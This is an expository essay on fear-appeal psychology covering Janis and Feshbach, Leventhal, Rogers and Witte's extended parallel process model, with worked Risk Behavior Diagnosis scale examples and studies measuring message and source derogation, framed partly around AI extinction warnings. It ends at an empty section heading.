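# Fear control and message derogation when warnings offer no way to act

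## What is a warning that frightens without offering a way to act?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a serious and likely harm to persuade people to do something about it. Governments use fear appeals against smoking and drunk driving, and advertisers use them to sell life insurance and deodorant. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach (1953) gave two examples: doctors who urge people to visit cancer clinics by pointing to the danger of missing early symptoms, and political groups that play up the threat of war. Most fear appeals come with a remedy, but psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that those without one can backfire, because a frightened audience with no way to act may turn against the message or whoever delivers it.

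Suppose a university clinic prints two leaflets about tetanus. Readers of both learn that the bacteria live in soil and enter through cuts, that the muscles lock in painful spasms, and that some patients die. Both also include a reminder that anyone who gardens or plays football gets cuts. The first leaflet ends with a paragraph about an injection that prevents tetanus, free at the clinic on weekday afternoons. The second leaflet is identical except that it leaves out this paragraph.

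The content the leaflets share bears on perceived threat, which combines how severe a person thinks a harm is with how likely they think it is to reach them. A student who has never gone near a garden can accept that tetanus kills and still feel no threat. The paragraph about the injection bears on perceived efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a response works, in this case that the injection prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry the response out. A student who faints at needles may trust the vaccine but doubt that she can go through with the injection. Leventhal and Watts (1966), in *Sources of resistance to fear-arousing communications on smoking and lung cancer*, saw both kinds of doubt as possible obstacles for frightened smokers, who may think the advice useless or feel unable to follow it. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018),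 in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, count severity, susceptibility (the likelihood part of threat), response efficacy and self-efficacy as the four components of a threat appeal. For a study of indoor tanning, they edited a public service film into segments that matched the four components.

The word "perceived" matters because readers bring their own knowledge and beliefs to a leaflet. The paragraph missing from the second leaflet makes little difference to someone who already knows about tetanus injections. Even when the paragraph is there, as in the first leaflet, it does little good if the reader distrusts vaccines.

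By some definitions, the second leaflet is not a fear appeal, because it recommends nothing. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, quotes the communication researcher Kim Witte, who wrote that fear appeals describe the terrible things that will happen to people who do not do what the message recommends. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte observed that public information about risks often lacks any solution, and suggested that this may be a key reason people respond badly to it. She thought research on fear appeals might apply directly to these messages, since they frighten people too.

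A defensive reaction is any response that protects a person from an unwelcome message without reducing the danger it describes. The student with the second leaflet might stop thinking about tetanus, decide that the leaflet exaggerates (message derogation), or decide that the clinic is scaring people to get a bigger budget (source derogation).

### Fear without relief

The suspicion that the second leaflet turns readers against the clinic goes back to a research programme on attitude change that Carl Hovland directed at Yale. In 1953 he published *Communication and Persuasion* with Janis and Harold Kelley. The Yale group treated fear as a drive, a state of tension so unpleasant that people look for whatever will end it. If a message arouses fear and then supplies a convincing remedy, the listener feels relief, which rewards them for accepting the advice. If the remedy does not bring enough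 relief, the listener has to find it elsewhere. As Dillard and colleagues summarise the book, such a listener may stop paying attention, become aggressive toward the source, or avoid similar messages in future. Simpson finds much the same list in Janis and Feshbach's 1953 paper, where the aggression probably takes the form of rejecting the communicator's arguments.

Janis and Feshbach ran their experiment at the high school in Greenwich, Connecticut, with a freshman class of 200 pupils, whom they divided at random into four groups. Three groups heard a fifteen-minute lecture on dental hygiene, with the same speaker, the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on brushing. The pictures differed, and so did some of the wording. In the minimal version the pupils saw X-rays, drawings of cavities and photographs of healthy teeth. In the moderate version they saw photographs of mild decay.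 The strong version had realistic photographs of rotten teeth and diseased gums, and lines addressed to the pupils in person, such as "This can happen to you." The fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye. All the pupils answered questions about their dental habits a week before the lecture and again a week after. Severin and Tankard (1979), in *Communication Theories*, give the results:

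| Change in following the dental advice | Strong fear | Moderate fear | Minimal fear | Lecture on the eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than before | 28% | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| Less than before | 20% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| No change | 52% | 34% | 36% | 56% |

The percentage of pupils who improved exceeded the percentage who slipped by 36 points after the minimal lecture, 22 after the moderate one and 8 after the strong one. After the lecture on the eye, the two percentages were equal. The pupils who heard the strong lecture had learned as much about teeth as the others. But according to William Allen's abstract of the paper in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, they differed in their opinion of the lecture. They rated it more interesting and of higher quality than the other groups rated theirs, yet they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. A week later, the experimenters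 gave the pupils a contrary message, that it does not matter which toothbrush one uses. The pupils who had heard the minimal lecture resisted this message best.

Janis and Feshbach concluded that when a message arouses strong fear and does not fully relieve it, the audience becomes motivated "to ignore or to minimize the importance of the threat." This conclusion is close to the claim about the second leaflet, but it goes beyond what they tested. They varied the fear but gave the same brushing advice in every version of the lecture, and inferred that this advice had left the most frightened pupils unrelieved.

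Another possible explanation is that some of the complaints were fair. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, pointed out that high school students know careless brushing rarely leads to mouths like the ones on the slides. Anyone who calls a criticism defensive has to consider this possibility, because a person protecting herself from fear and a person who has noticed an exaggeration may use the same words.

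A year later, Janis and Feshbach's own reanalysis weakened the result further. Wahrman (1963) reports in *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes* that the minimal lecture's advantage came from pupils with high everyday anxiety, while neither lecture persuaded the calmer ones. The reanalysis included some additional pupils, and the strong and minimal groups no longer differed in how well they resisted the contrary message, or even in how anxious the lecture had made them.

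### What people say while they read

*An Experimental Study of Psychological Resistances to Fear Arousing Communications* (Janis and Terwilliger, 1962) examined what people think as they take in a warning, which their dental habits cannot show. The experimenters first interviewed 31 adults, 25 men and 6 women, about smoking. Each person then read one of two versions of a text on smoking and lung cancer, one card at a time, while the experimenters recorded any remarks. Both versions had the same fifteen paragraphs on the link between smoking and cancer. The high-threat version had seven more, which did not mention smoking and dwelt on the pain, bodily damage and deaths that lung cancer causes.

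Readers of the high-threat version made more spontaneous remarks that showed discomfort, and Janis and Terwilliger took this as evidence that strong fear motivates people to build up resistance to a message's arguments. Theirs is the first study in this line to record resistance as it happened, but it is very small, and the high-threat readers had seven extra paragraphs to remark on. Later accounts disagree about whether the resistance made the message less persuasive. Wahrman says the two groups changed their attitudes toward smoking by the same amount. Stern (1970), in *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions*, says that acceptance fell as fear rose and that the high-threat readers could paraphrase fewer of the arguments.

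Wahrman complained that, in all the research up to 1963, experimenters had counted how many people rejected a message without describing how they rejected it, whether by not listening, distorting what they heard or discrediting the speaker. To study this, he used 96 people and a set of tape recordings in favour of community fallout shelters, some more frightening than others. The frightening tapes caused no more discomfort than the mild ones, so the experiment could not show what fear does. But he had also asked the listeners whether the speaker was biased, whether he was an expert and whether his message rested on facts. Listeners whose attitudes had not changed tended to say the facts were shaky, as did those who thought the speaker was not an expert. Doubting the facts may have been a defence against the message, or it may have been why they were not persuaded in the first place, and his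 figures cannot separate the two.

Unlike these experimenters, Stern offered some of his subjects no remedy. He had people read a mild or an alarming account of the dangers of blasts of white noise, and told most of them about a painkiller that would help. He described the tablet as either 95% or 15% effective, and said that taking it meant going without food and drink for either one hour or ten. Two other groups read only about the danger. Stern predicted that people offered a weak or burdensome remedy would play down the danger, especially if he had frightened them more. They were less willing to take the tablet, as he had predicted, but none of his predictions about playing down the danger came true. According to his review of earlier work, however, a 1966 study by Chu had found that defensive reactions increase with fear when the solution is ineffective. Stern asked his own subjects how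 painful the noise would be and how long its effects would last, so anyone who thought he was a fraud had little opportunity to say so.

### Controlling the danger and controlling the fear

By then, many other findings competed with the dental result. Howard Leventhal, also at Yale, had tried to frighten seniors into having free tetanus injections. Stuteville reports that strong fear persuaded more of them than moderate fear. Stern reports more precisely that strong fear improved attitudes and intentions in that study but did not change how many students had the injection, though it did in two later tetanus studies. He also notes that in this group of studies fear increased acceptance only among people who had received a specific plan of action. Stuteville's explanation was that a person can remove the threat of tetanus with a single act, two blocks away, without giving up anything they treasure,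 while a smoker cannot do the same with lung cancer.

The theories of the time had trouble with such a mixture. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, write them out as a chain of correlations. Let *x* be the amount of frightening material in a message, *y* the fear that the audience feels and *z* how closely the audience's attitudes come to match the recommendation. Then

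*r*<sub>xz</sub> = *r*<sub>xy</sub> × *r*<sub>yz</sub>

Everyone agreed that the first link, *r*<sub>xy</sub>, is positive, since stronger messages cause more fear. They disagreed about the second, *r*<sub>yz</sub>, which links fear to acceptance of the advice. If fear leads people to accept advice, this link is positive and strong messages work better, but if fear makes people resist, it is negative and mild messages work better. Janis came to prefer a curve in which acceptance rises with fear up to a point and then falls. In all three accounts, the message affects acceptance through fear.

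In 1970, Leventhal replaced the single chain with a parallel response model, in which a frightening message sets off two processes. Danger control is responding to a threat by trying to reduce the danger, as when the student focuses on where the clinic is and when it opens. Fear control is responding by trying to reduce the fear, so the student focuses on her own queasiness and does what makes it stop. Throwing the leaflet away can reduce her fear, but it does nothing about the bacteria. Deciding that the clinic can't be trusted might reduce her fear even more, because it removes the reason to be afraid. The two processes can happen at the same time, and fear control can interfere with danger control. Leventhal still expected that more fear would usually lead to more persuasion.

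This could account for both the tetanus results and the dental results, but it drew criticism. Ronald Rogers, a psychologist, objected in 1975 that Leventhal had not specified what in a message sets off one process or the other. Boster and Mongeau went further and judged the model untestable because any experimental result would be consistent with it. For example, if readers of the second leaflet denounce the clinic, that counts as fear control, and if they ask a doctor about tetanus, that counts as danger control.

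In Rogers's protection motivation theory, a message must convey the severity of the harm, its probability and a remedy. These three factors multiply, so if any one is zero, the reader has no motivation to protect themselves. The theory therefore predicts that readers who know of no remedy would not act on the second leaflet. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy to the theory and tested it on 153 undergraduates who smoked. Witte's extended parallel process model later combined Rogers's factors with Leventhal's two processes to predict when a lack of motivation would turn into hostility, which Rogers's theory had not done.

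Tetanus is an easy case because a remedy exists and the clinic only has to mention it. An AI extinction warning, a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, may be a harder case. The harm could hardly be more severe, and an ordinary reader who believes the warning may find no equivalent of the free injection. People who give these warnings have also met with a good deal of scorn, some for their arguments and some for their motives. Do the warnings really leave the public without a clear action? If they do, does fear that people can't act on explain the attacks, or do the critics have other reasons, including that they think the warnings are wrong?

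## How does the extended parallel process model explain rejection?

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages fail. In her view, the theories of Janis, Leventhal and Rogers could explain why stronger warnings often persuade more people, but not why some strong warnings have no effect or the opposite effect. In her model, people accept a warning because of what they think about the threat and the remedy, and reject it because of their fear.

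*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) points out that earlier theorists put everyone who did not follow a warning's advice into a single group. Witte divided this group into people who never felt threatened and people who felt threatened and were controlling their fear. The two are easy to confuse because neither group does what the warning recommends.

### Two appraisals

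Ferrara and colleagues explain the steps with a musical that Roberto helped to design for rural Bangladesh. It lasted about 25 minutes and encouraged women with breast problems to go to a local clinic for free cancer screening. A woman in the audience first appraises the threat. If she thinks she is unlikely to get breast cancer, or that it is not serious, she has no reason to pay attention to the rest, whatever she would have thought of the screening. In the model, this outcome is called "no response."

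If a woman in the audience thinks that breast cancer is serious and that she could get it, she becomes frightened and makes a second appraisal, of efficacy, asking herself whether screening works and whether she has the time and money for it. If she answers yes to both, she starts to think about getting to the clinic, which is danger control. If either answer is no, she is still afraid and sees no way to remove the cause. She may then turn to fear control by ignoring the information, refusing to believe that the danger is real, or deciding that the performers are trying to manipulate her.

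Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* gives radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer, as an example of no response. In 1988 the US government announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but the public did very little, because people underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. People who thought their home probably had a serious problem were more inclined to test.

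Witte proposes that perceived threat determines how strongly people respond to a warning, and perceived efficacy determines whether they control the danger or their fear. So people who attack a warning out of fear must first have taken the threat seriously, and the more seriously they took it, the harder they should attack. People who never believed the warning should ignore it. The model therefore doesn't obviously explain why someone who finds a threat implausible would argue against it at length.

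Han (2016), in *The Fear Management Model*, reviews the model in detail. Han's summary and Witte's own accounts give these main propositions:

- When perceived threat is low, people do not process the message any further, whatever they think of the remedy.
- When perceived efficacy is high, people accept the message more as the threat grows.
- When perceived efficacy is low, people reject the message more as the threat grows.
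- When perceived efficacy is moderate, acceptance rises with threat at first and then falls.
- Thoughts about threat and efficacy lead to danger control, and fear leads to fear control.
- Fear can contribute indirectly to danger control when efficacy is high, because it makes the threat seem greater.
- Differences between people, such as anxiety or past experience, affect the outcome through perceived threat and perceived efficacy.

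Lucy Popova reviewed the research on the model in 2012 and counted twelve propositions. Researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them, and none of the twelve had unequivocal support.

### The critical point

In the second appraisal, Witte thinks people weigh a remedy against the threat, deliberately or automatically, to decide whether anything can prevent the harm. For example, an umbrella is a poor remedy for a hurricane even though it works well in rain. Danger control dominates as long as perceived efficacy is greater than perceived threat. Fear control takes over at the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy.

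Suppose a campaign makes a threat look steadily worse while people's confidence in the remedy stays the same. The critical point is where the threat seems too much for them, and they stop trying to reduce the danger and start to cope with their fear. People with high efficacy never reach it. They always feel able to deal with the threat, so each increase gives them more reason to follow the advice. People with low efficacy reach it immediately, because they see no workable way to avert even a modest threat. People with moderate efficacy follow the advice more closely as the threat rises to a moderate level, then reach the critical point if it rises further.

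The model would reconcile some older findings. Moderate efficacy makes persuasion rise and then fall as fear increases, the pattern Janis came to expect. High efficacy would explain why fear helped persuade the Yale seniors in the tetanus study.

Witte also disagrees with Leventhal, who thought people could control danger and fear at the same time. She expects one process to dominate, because someone who is denying the threat of AIDS is not asking a partner to use condoms.

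### Scoring a person who lives beside a reactor

Witte turned the weighing of efficacy against threat into a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale. In her presentation of it, The Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters*, a health worker names one threat and one recommended response, and people rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements are about efficacy and six are about threat. The formula is

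critical value = sum of efficacy ratings − sum of threat ratings

Each sum can range from 6 to 30. A positive value means the person is in danger control, and a negative value means fear control. Witte's example is 15 − 19 = −4, which indicates fear control.

A hypothetical woman lives beside a nuclear reactor and has no car. The threat is radiation sickness after an accident, and the recommended response is to evacuate when the siren sounds. She fills in the scale twice, before and after a neighbour promises her a seat in his car.

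| Statement | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating is effective against radiation sickness | 4 | 4 |
| Evacuating works | 4 | 4 |
| If I evacuate, I am less likely to get radiation sickness | 5 | 5 |
| I am able to evacuate | 4 | 4 |
| I have the transport to evacuate | 2 | 5 |
| I can easily evacuate | 3 | 3 |
| **Perceived efficacy** | **22** | **25** |
| Radiation sickness is severe | 5 | 5 |
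| It has serious consequences | 5 | 5 |
| It is extremely harmful | 5 | 5 |
| I am likely to get it | 2 | 2 |
| I am at risk of getting it | 3 | 3 |
| It is possible that I will get it | 4 | 4 |
| **Perceived threat** | **24** | **24** |
| **Critical value** | **−2** | **+1** |

Before the offer, the model predicts that she will try to reduce her fear. She might avoid thinking about the reactor, tell herself that it can't fail, or dismiss a leaflet about accidents as scaremongering. After the offer, it predicts that she will learn the evacuation route and pack a bag. She is in as much danger as before, and she knows it, since none of her threat ratings has changed. (In reality, the offer would probably also raise her rating for how easily she can evacuate, which would strengthen the effect.)

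Witte advises campaigners to talk only about the remedy when the value is negative, because the person is already too scared. When the value is positive, they can also mention the threat to keep the person motivated.

### Messages without a remedy

The woman in the example has heard of an evacuation plan, but many warnings, like the second tetanus leaflet, offer no plan. According to Witte, when a warning leaves out the remedy, rather than saying that none exists, people judge efficacy from past experience and prior beliefs. Two readers of the same leaflet may therefore end up on opposite sides of the critical point.

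Readers with no prior beliefs about efficacy are harder to classify. Witte lists three reasons why people may conclude that they can't prevent a threat: they think the response is futile, they think they can't carry it out, or they have never thought about efficacy. The third reason implies that a warning about an unfamiliar danger has the same effect as low perceived efficacy if it omits efficacy information. Later in the same chapter, she writes that people are more likely to resort to fear control when a message has no efficacy information. The two statements are compatible if most people who hear about a new hazard have no idea what to do about it. But that depends on the audience, so a researcher can't determine it from the warning alone.

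Witte's example of such a gap comes from the months after the Chernobyl accident, when European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, an average of 11% of residents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know how accidents are prevented and what exposure to radioactivity does. Witte concluded that officials had tried to lower perceived threat when people wanted more control. The poll supports her view of what people wanted to know, but it did not measure whether the reassurance made anyone reject the officials' messages.

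### Can efficacy and threat be subtracted?

Subtracting one rating from the other requires a common unit, and it is hard to see what that would be here. The woman by the reactor gives a 4 to "evacuating works" and a 4 to "it is possible that I will get it", but the first 4 may not cancel out the second.

Witte's 1995 chapter has a version of the formula that tries to deal with this. She first standardises both scores, so that each one shows how far a person is above or below the average of the sample, measured in standard deviations:

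discriminating value = *z*<sub>efficacy</sub> − *z*<sub>threat</sub>

Han objects that this still makes no sense, because the two standard scores measure different kinds of thing. Standardising also causes a new problem, because a person's result now depends on everyone else's answers. Suppose the woman's neighbours have an average threat score of 26 with a standard deviation of 2, and an average efficacy score of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Her first set of answers, 24 for threat and 22 for efficacy, then gives

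0.5 − (−1) = +1.5

The same answers that put her in fear control on the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale now put her in danger control. Since both standardised scores average zero across the sample, the formula could never classify a whole town as being in fear control. In Witte's two studies, it split the participants almost evenly, 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. Other researchers scale the scores differently. *Risk perception related to COVID-19 among the Iranian general population*, for example, uses a range of 0 to 100.

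Witte justified the subtraction by citing experiments in which threat and efficacy interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. But in a subtraction, each additional point of efficacy adds one point to the result, whatever the level of threat.

Popova also objected that the difference does not show whether the two scores are high or low, a point repeated by Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*. A man in the same town who strongly disagrees with nearly every statement might score 6 for efficacy and 8 for threat, giving him a critical value of −2, the same as the woman's. The scale would place him in fear control, although under the model he should not respond at all, because he sees hardly any threat.

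Threat is also hard to measure when the harm is terrible. In her pilot work, Witte found that nearly everyone called AIDS extremely serious, so their ratings barely differed. She instead asked students to rank seven ways to die, including drowning, torture and being buried alive in sand. The Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale returned to ordinary ratings. Someone who gives the maximum for all three statements about severity, and the minimum for all three about their own risk, has a threat score of 18. If they are only moderately confident in the remedy, with an efficacy score of 17, the scale classifies them as being in fear control, even though they are sure the harm will not happen to them. Ferrara and colleagues would predict no response, because they hold that a person feels threatened only when both severity and susceptibility are high.

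Gould and colleagues tried the scale on 121 Aboriginal smokers in New South Wales, and 102 of them (84%) scored zero or below. Such scores are supposed to indicate fear control, so these smokers should have had little intention to quit. But 62% of them had a high intention to quit. Negative scores were associated with greater intention to quit, and were not associated with denial and avoidance.

The model did better when Gould and colleagues set the subtraction aside and sorted the smokers by whether each score was high or low. Smokers who scored high on both threat and efficacy tended to intend to quit, as Witte would predict. But those with high threat and low efficacy showed no particular tendency to denial or avoidance, and they were more likely than others to ban smoking at home, which controls part of the danger. Denial and avoidance were significantly more common only among smokers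 with low threat and low efficacy, where 15 out of 19 scored high, although the model predicts no response from this group.

Gould and colleagues suggest that even the "low" threat in this group was high enough to cause fear control. Alternatively, denial may already have lowered the smokers' threat ratings. If the woman by the reactor persuades herself that an accident is impossible, her three ratings for personal risk each drop to 1 and her threat score falls from 24 to 18. If her efficacy score stays at 22, her critical value rises from −2 to +4. Her result would then indicate danger control, although she has only denied the danger. A single questionnaire can't distinguish a person who never felt threatened from one who has persuaded herself that she is safe.

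### Predicting the critical point

A formula that puts the critical point, where threat overtakes efficacy, at zero makes a definite prediction, but Witte accepted that this point probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual. Han, drawing on Popova, reports that researchers have never measured either of the model's two thresholds, which are the amount of threat that starts the second appraisal and the point at which fear control takes over.

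Researchers can easily use Witte's extended parallel process model to explain any result after the fact. They can infer that people's efficacy was high if a stronger warning persuades them, low if it backfires, and moderate if acceptance rises and then falls. Boster and Mongeau had made much the same complaint about Leventhal's model. Witte's model can avoid this problem only if researchers establish efficacy independently of the reaction they want to explain, by measuring it beforehand or varying the remedy in an experiment.

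Witte also suggested a rough way to predict which hazards will provoke fear control. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had found that people judge hazards largely by how much they dread them and how unknown they seem. Witte proposed that dread resembles high threat and that unfamiliarity resembles low efficacy. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, which people both dread and find unfamiliar, should then lead to fear control, while handguns and aviation should lead to danger control. She admitted that the match is imperfect. People can be familiar with a hazard without knowing how to avoid it. For example, everyone knows what a handgun does, but few people know how to avoid being shot by a stranger.

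### Why attack the message instead of avoiding it?

Even if a researcher could establish that someone is in fear control, the model would not predict what form it takes. Ferrara and colleagues list avoidance, denial and rejecting the message as manipulative, and give no rule for predicting which will occur. Witte treats them as distinct, with separate questions for each in her *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* (2010), but none of the model's main propositions specifies when a frightened person will call a message exaggerated instead of putting it out of mind. The critical value does not distinguish these two responses either, since the woman by the reactor has a value of −2 in both cases.

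The model is also vague about whom frightened people get angry at. In one passage of the 1995 chapter, Witte describes people who feel helpless and become angry at the communicator for manipulating them. In another, they lash out at whoever they think is producing the threat, and she counts angry protests against a reactor as fear control. The target matters because a resident who is furious with the scientist who published the accident risks has rejected the warning, while one who is furious with the company that runs the reactor may fully believe it.

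In 2013 the communication researcher Jiyeon So proposed an extension that deals with part of this problem. It adds anxiety and coping style to Witte's model, which So argued still did not capture fear as an emotion. People known as monitors habitually look for information about a threat, while blunters distract themselves from it. As Han describes the extension, people who find that efficacy falls short of the threat may look for more information and reappraise their options before they turn to fear control. A monitor beside the reactor might spend the evening reading about evacuation routes and could end up in danger control without a campaign, while a blunter would be more likely to turn on the television as a distraction.

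So's extension helps explain why some people avoid a subject and others pursue it, but not why anyone would attack the message. It also adds a delay before rejection. A monitor who will eventually reject the warning may at first look like an interested reader, so an experimenter who asks for reactions straight after the warning could miss the rejection.

Witte herself came to think that emotion had too small a role in the model. In a 2013 article that Han quotes, she called the model's "heavy focus on cognition" its major flaw. Han also reports that an earlier study of hers did not find more fear among people with low efficacy, although the model predicts that high threat and low efficacy together heighten fear.

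Witte's own early data raise a more basic doubt about whether derogation is a form of fear control at all. In the larger of the two studies in her 1995 chapter, 146 students read a message about preventing AIDS and answered questions about it. She expected students whose threat scores outweighed their efficacy scores to be more likely than the others to call the message exaggerated, distorted or overblown. They did so slightly less (an average of 2.14 against 2.39) and felt slightly more manipulated (2.53 against 2.40), but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Witte suggested that students who were already controlling the danger might play down a message about AIDS because they believed they were adequately protected. For example, a student who always uses condoms could find another warning overblown without being afraid. She left it to future research to determine whether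 playing down a message belongs to fear control or danger control.

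## What counts as derogation, and how is it measured?

A student who calls an AIDS message overblown may be frightened, may already be protecting herself, or may be right. To find out which, researchers first have to separate her complaint from other ways of rejecting a warning, but studies often pool denial, avoidance, reactance, message derogation and source derogation.

A student who reads the tetanus leaflet without the injection might avoid the subject, or derogate the leaflet or the clinic. Another might tell himself that he could never catch tetanus, which is denial. A keen gardener might get angry because she feels the clinic is trying to keep her out of her garden. This is reactance, the anger and counterarguing people show when they feel a message threatens their freedom to choose.

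The table gives a questionnaire item for each reaction. The denial item comes from Dillard and colleagues, and the avoidance and message derogation items come from Witte's questionnaire on skin cancer. The reactance item comes from *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a test of anti-smoking messages. The source derogation item is a paraphrase of a question from Wahrman's 1963 study of fallout shelters.

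| Reaction | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Denial | "I told myself that there is no real possibility that tanning will harm me." |
| Avoidance | "When I suntan, I try to not think about skin cancer." |
| Reactance | "The message threatened my freedom to choose." |
| Message derogation | "This message was overblown." |
| Source derogation | Was the speaker biased? |

Witte's questionnaire also has four items on perceived manipulation. People rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that the message was manipulative, was misleading, was exploitative, and tried to manipulate them. She scores these separately from message derogation, which is roughly a complaint about the message's facts rather than its purpose. A complaint about purpose is close to source derogation, because the purpose is that of the people who wrote the message. It is also close to reactance. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking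 Cessation Campaigns?* uses a nearly identical item, "The message tried to manipulate me", as part of its measure of perceived threat to freedom. The same answer can therefore be evidence of fear control in one study and of reactance in another.

Studies define avoidance just as inconsistently. Blumberg, in *Guarding Against Threatening HIV Prevention Messages*, distinguishes people who ignore all messages, people who distract themselves from the frightening parts, and people who try to stop thinking about what they have learned. In *Psychological predictors of intention and avoidance of attending organized mammography screening*, a Norwegian study, the "defensive avoidance" scale includes the statement "My health is too good at the moment to worry about breast cancer", which sounds more like denial. *The impact of self-affirmation on defensive processing of health messages* (He, 2016), a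 meta-analysis of 55 studies, even classifies ratings of a message as distorted or exaggerated as defensive avoidance. If a study reports that people "avoided" a warning, they may have looked away from it or argued with it.

### The missing questions about the source

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, define source derogation as dismissing a source's credibility, or questioning its expertise or trustworthiness. Researchers who study frightening messages seldom ask about it separately. Witte's questionnaire has no item about the message's author. Witte also lists the eleven outcomes most often measured in the 55 studies, with the more specific measures behind each, and none is a judgment of the source. Witte's list of cognitive defences includes message derogation, avoidance and denial, but not source derogation. It cites Good and Abraham's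 *Measuring defensive responses to threatening messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of the measures.

Dillard and colleagues' scale for "source/issue derogation" mostly concerns the issue. In their tanning study, all three items are about people or messages exaggerating the danger. In their Ebola study, two items name the media and the government, but only as overreacting. Someone could agree with every item and still think the journalists and officials were honest and competent. We can therefore learn little from these scales about attacks on a person's motives.

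Such attacks may also have little to do with fear. Fransen and colleagues note that people trust advertisers less than they trust other consumers, and that voters derogate the source when a message comes from an opposing candidate. They also report one researcher's view that source derogation takes less effort than counterarguing, because it only requires judging who is speaking. *When the Shot Backfires* lists source derogation as a common response to scientific claims that threaten people's freedom, consistency, self-concept or social identity.

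### One reaction or several?

Dillard and colleagues wanted to know whether defensive reactions are a single thing. They began with a list of eight:

- trying not to think about the danger
- trying not to feel anything about it
- fatalism, which accepts the danger but holds that nothing can be done
- derogation
- denial
- counterarguing
- bolstering, or dwelling on the benefits of the risky behaviour
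- risk normalisation, or telling oneself that everything is risky

Researchers ran the Ebola survey between 21 and 29 October 2014, around the time two nurses from the Dallas area were recovering from the disease. The 849 respondents were American adults, about half from in and around Dallas. The researchers did not show them a message, so they reported their reactions to the outbreak itself. Respondents had no practical way to protect themselves, so this was a real case of a threat without a remedy. The survey measured suppression (of thoughts and of feelings), fatalism and derogation on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were slightly below the midpoint, at 2.83 for suppression, 2.81 for fatalism and 2.90 for derogation.

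In the tanning study, 311 adults watched the edited film about melanoma, which advised them to avoid tanning beds altogether. Six to 21 days later, they answered questions about all eight reactions. Fewer than half of the adults (145) considered themselves indoor tanners.

The researchers compared four ways in which the reactions might fit together:

- **Primary factors.** The reactions are either all one thing or several separate things that may be related.
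- **One and done.** Any reaction is enough to bring relief, so a person uses only one. Someone who has dismissed the news as hype has no need to avoid it.
- **Styles.** Different people use different sets. For example, some might suppress their thoughts and feelings, while others combine bolstering with fatalism.
- **Second-order factor.** The reactions are distinct, but a general tendency to be defensive underlies them all.

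The researchers used factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, to test whether the reactions were all one thing. In the Ebola data, a single factor fitted badly, with an error of 0.137 on an index where they wanted less than 0.08. A model with three factors (suppression, fatalism and derogation) had an error of 0.052. People who suppressed their thoughts and feelings were somewhat more likely to derogate (a correlation of 0.34), but fatalism and derogation were unrelated (−0.02).

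Many people reported more than one reaction (35% of the Ebola sample and 28% of the tanning sample), so the idea that each person stops at one reaction did not hold. The idea that people have distinct styles of reacting had little more support. When the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, the groups differed mostly in how strongly they reacted overall, although one group in the Ebola data had its own pattern.

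The second-order factor also fitted the Ebola data worse than three separate factors did. Suppression was closely tied to the supposed general tendency (0.93), but fatalism (0.34) and derogation (0.35) were not, so a general defensiveness score would mostly have measured suppression.

The tanning data were less clear. Denial, derogation and counterarguing were so hard to tell apart that Dillard and colleagues merged them into one factor, which they called contesting. They also merged the two kinds of suppression. The correlations between the five remaining factors ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. This looks much more like a single tendency, but the statistics still mostly favoured separate factors, and the researchers rejected the second-order model "with some uncertainty". The high correlations may partly reflect the make-up of the sample. People who never use a tanning bed had little reason to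 agree with any of the items, and a large group that disagrees with everything raises the correlations between all the reactions.

Dillard and colleagues concluded that defensive reactions are related but distinct, based on two topics and on what people were able and willing to report about themselves. But derogation was easiest to distinguish from the other reactions in the Ebola survey, where people had no remedy.

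### What a single score hides

Researchers who add the reactions together, as Witte and Allen did in their 2000 meta-analysis, treat them as interchangeable. The Ebola correlations give an idea of how much this loses. Suppose a researcher puts suppression (*S*), fatalism (*F*) and derogation (*D*) on the same standard scale and adds them up. The correlation between derogation and the total is

(1 + *r*<sub>DS</sub> + *r*<sub>DF</sub>) / √(3 + 2(*r*<sub>DS</sub> + *r*<sub>DF</sub> + *r*<sub>SF</sub>))

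With the values 0.34, −0.02 and 0.33, this comes to 1.32 / 2.07, or about 0.64. Squaring it gives about 0.41, so the total would account for only about 40% of the differences between people in derogation, even though derogation is one of its three parts.

A total can also mislead about the effect of a remedy. Suppose leaving the injection out of the tetanus leaflet makes students avoid the subject more but doesn't change what they think of the leaflet. Their total would rise, and a researcher could correctly report that warnings without a remedy provoke defensive reactions, but readers could wrongly take this to mean that such warnings provoke derogation. If students avoided the subject more and derogated the leaflet less, the total might not change.

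Dillard and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report each reaction separately, even if they also give a total. Some studies of fear control have no separate figure for derogation. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, for example, measures fear control as denial, suppression and reappraisal.

### When the critics are right

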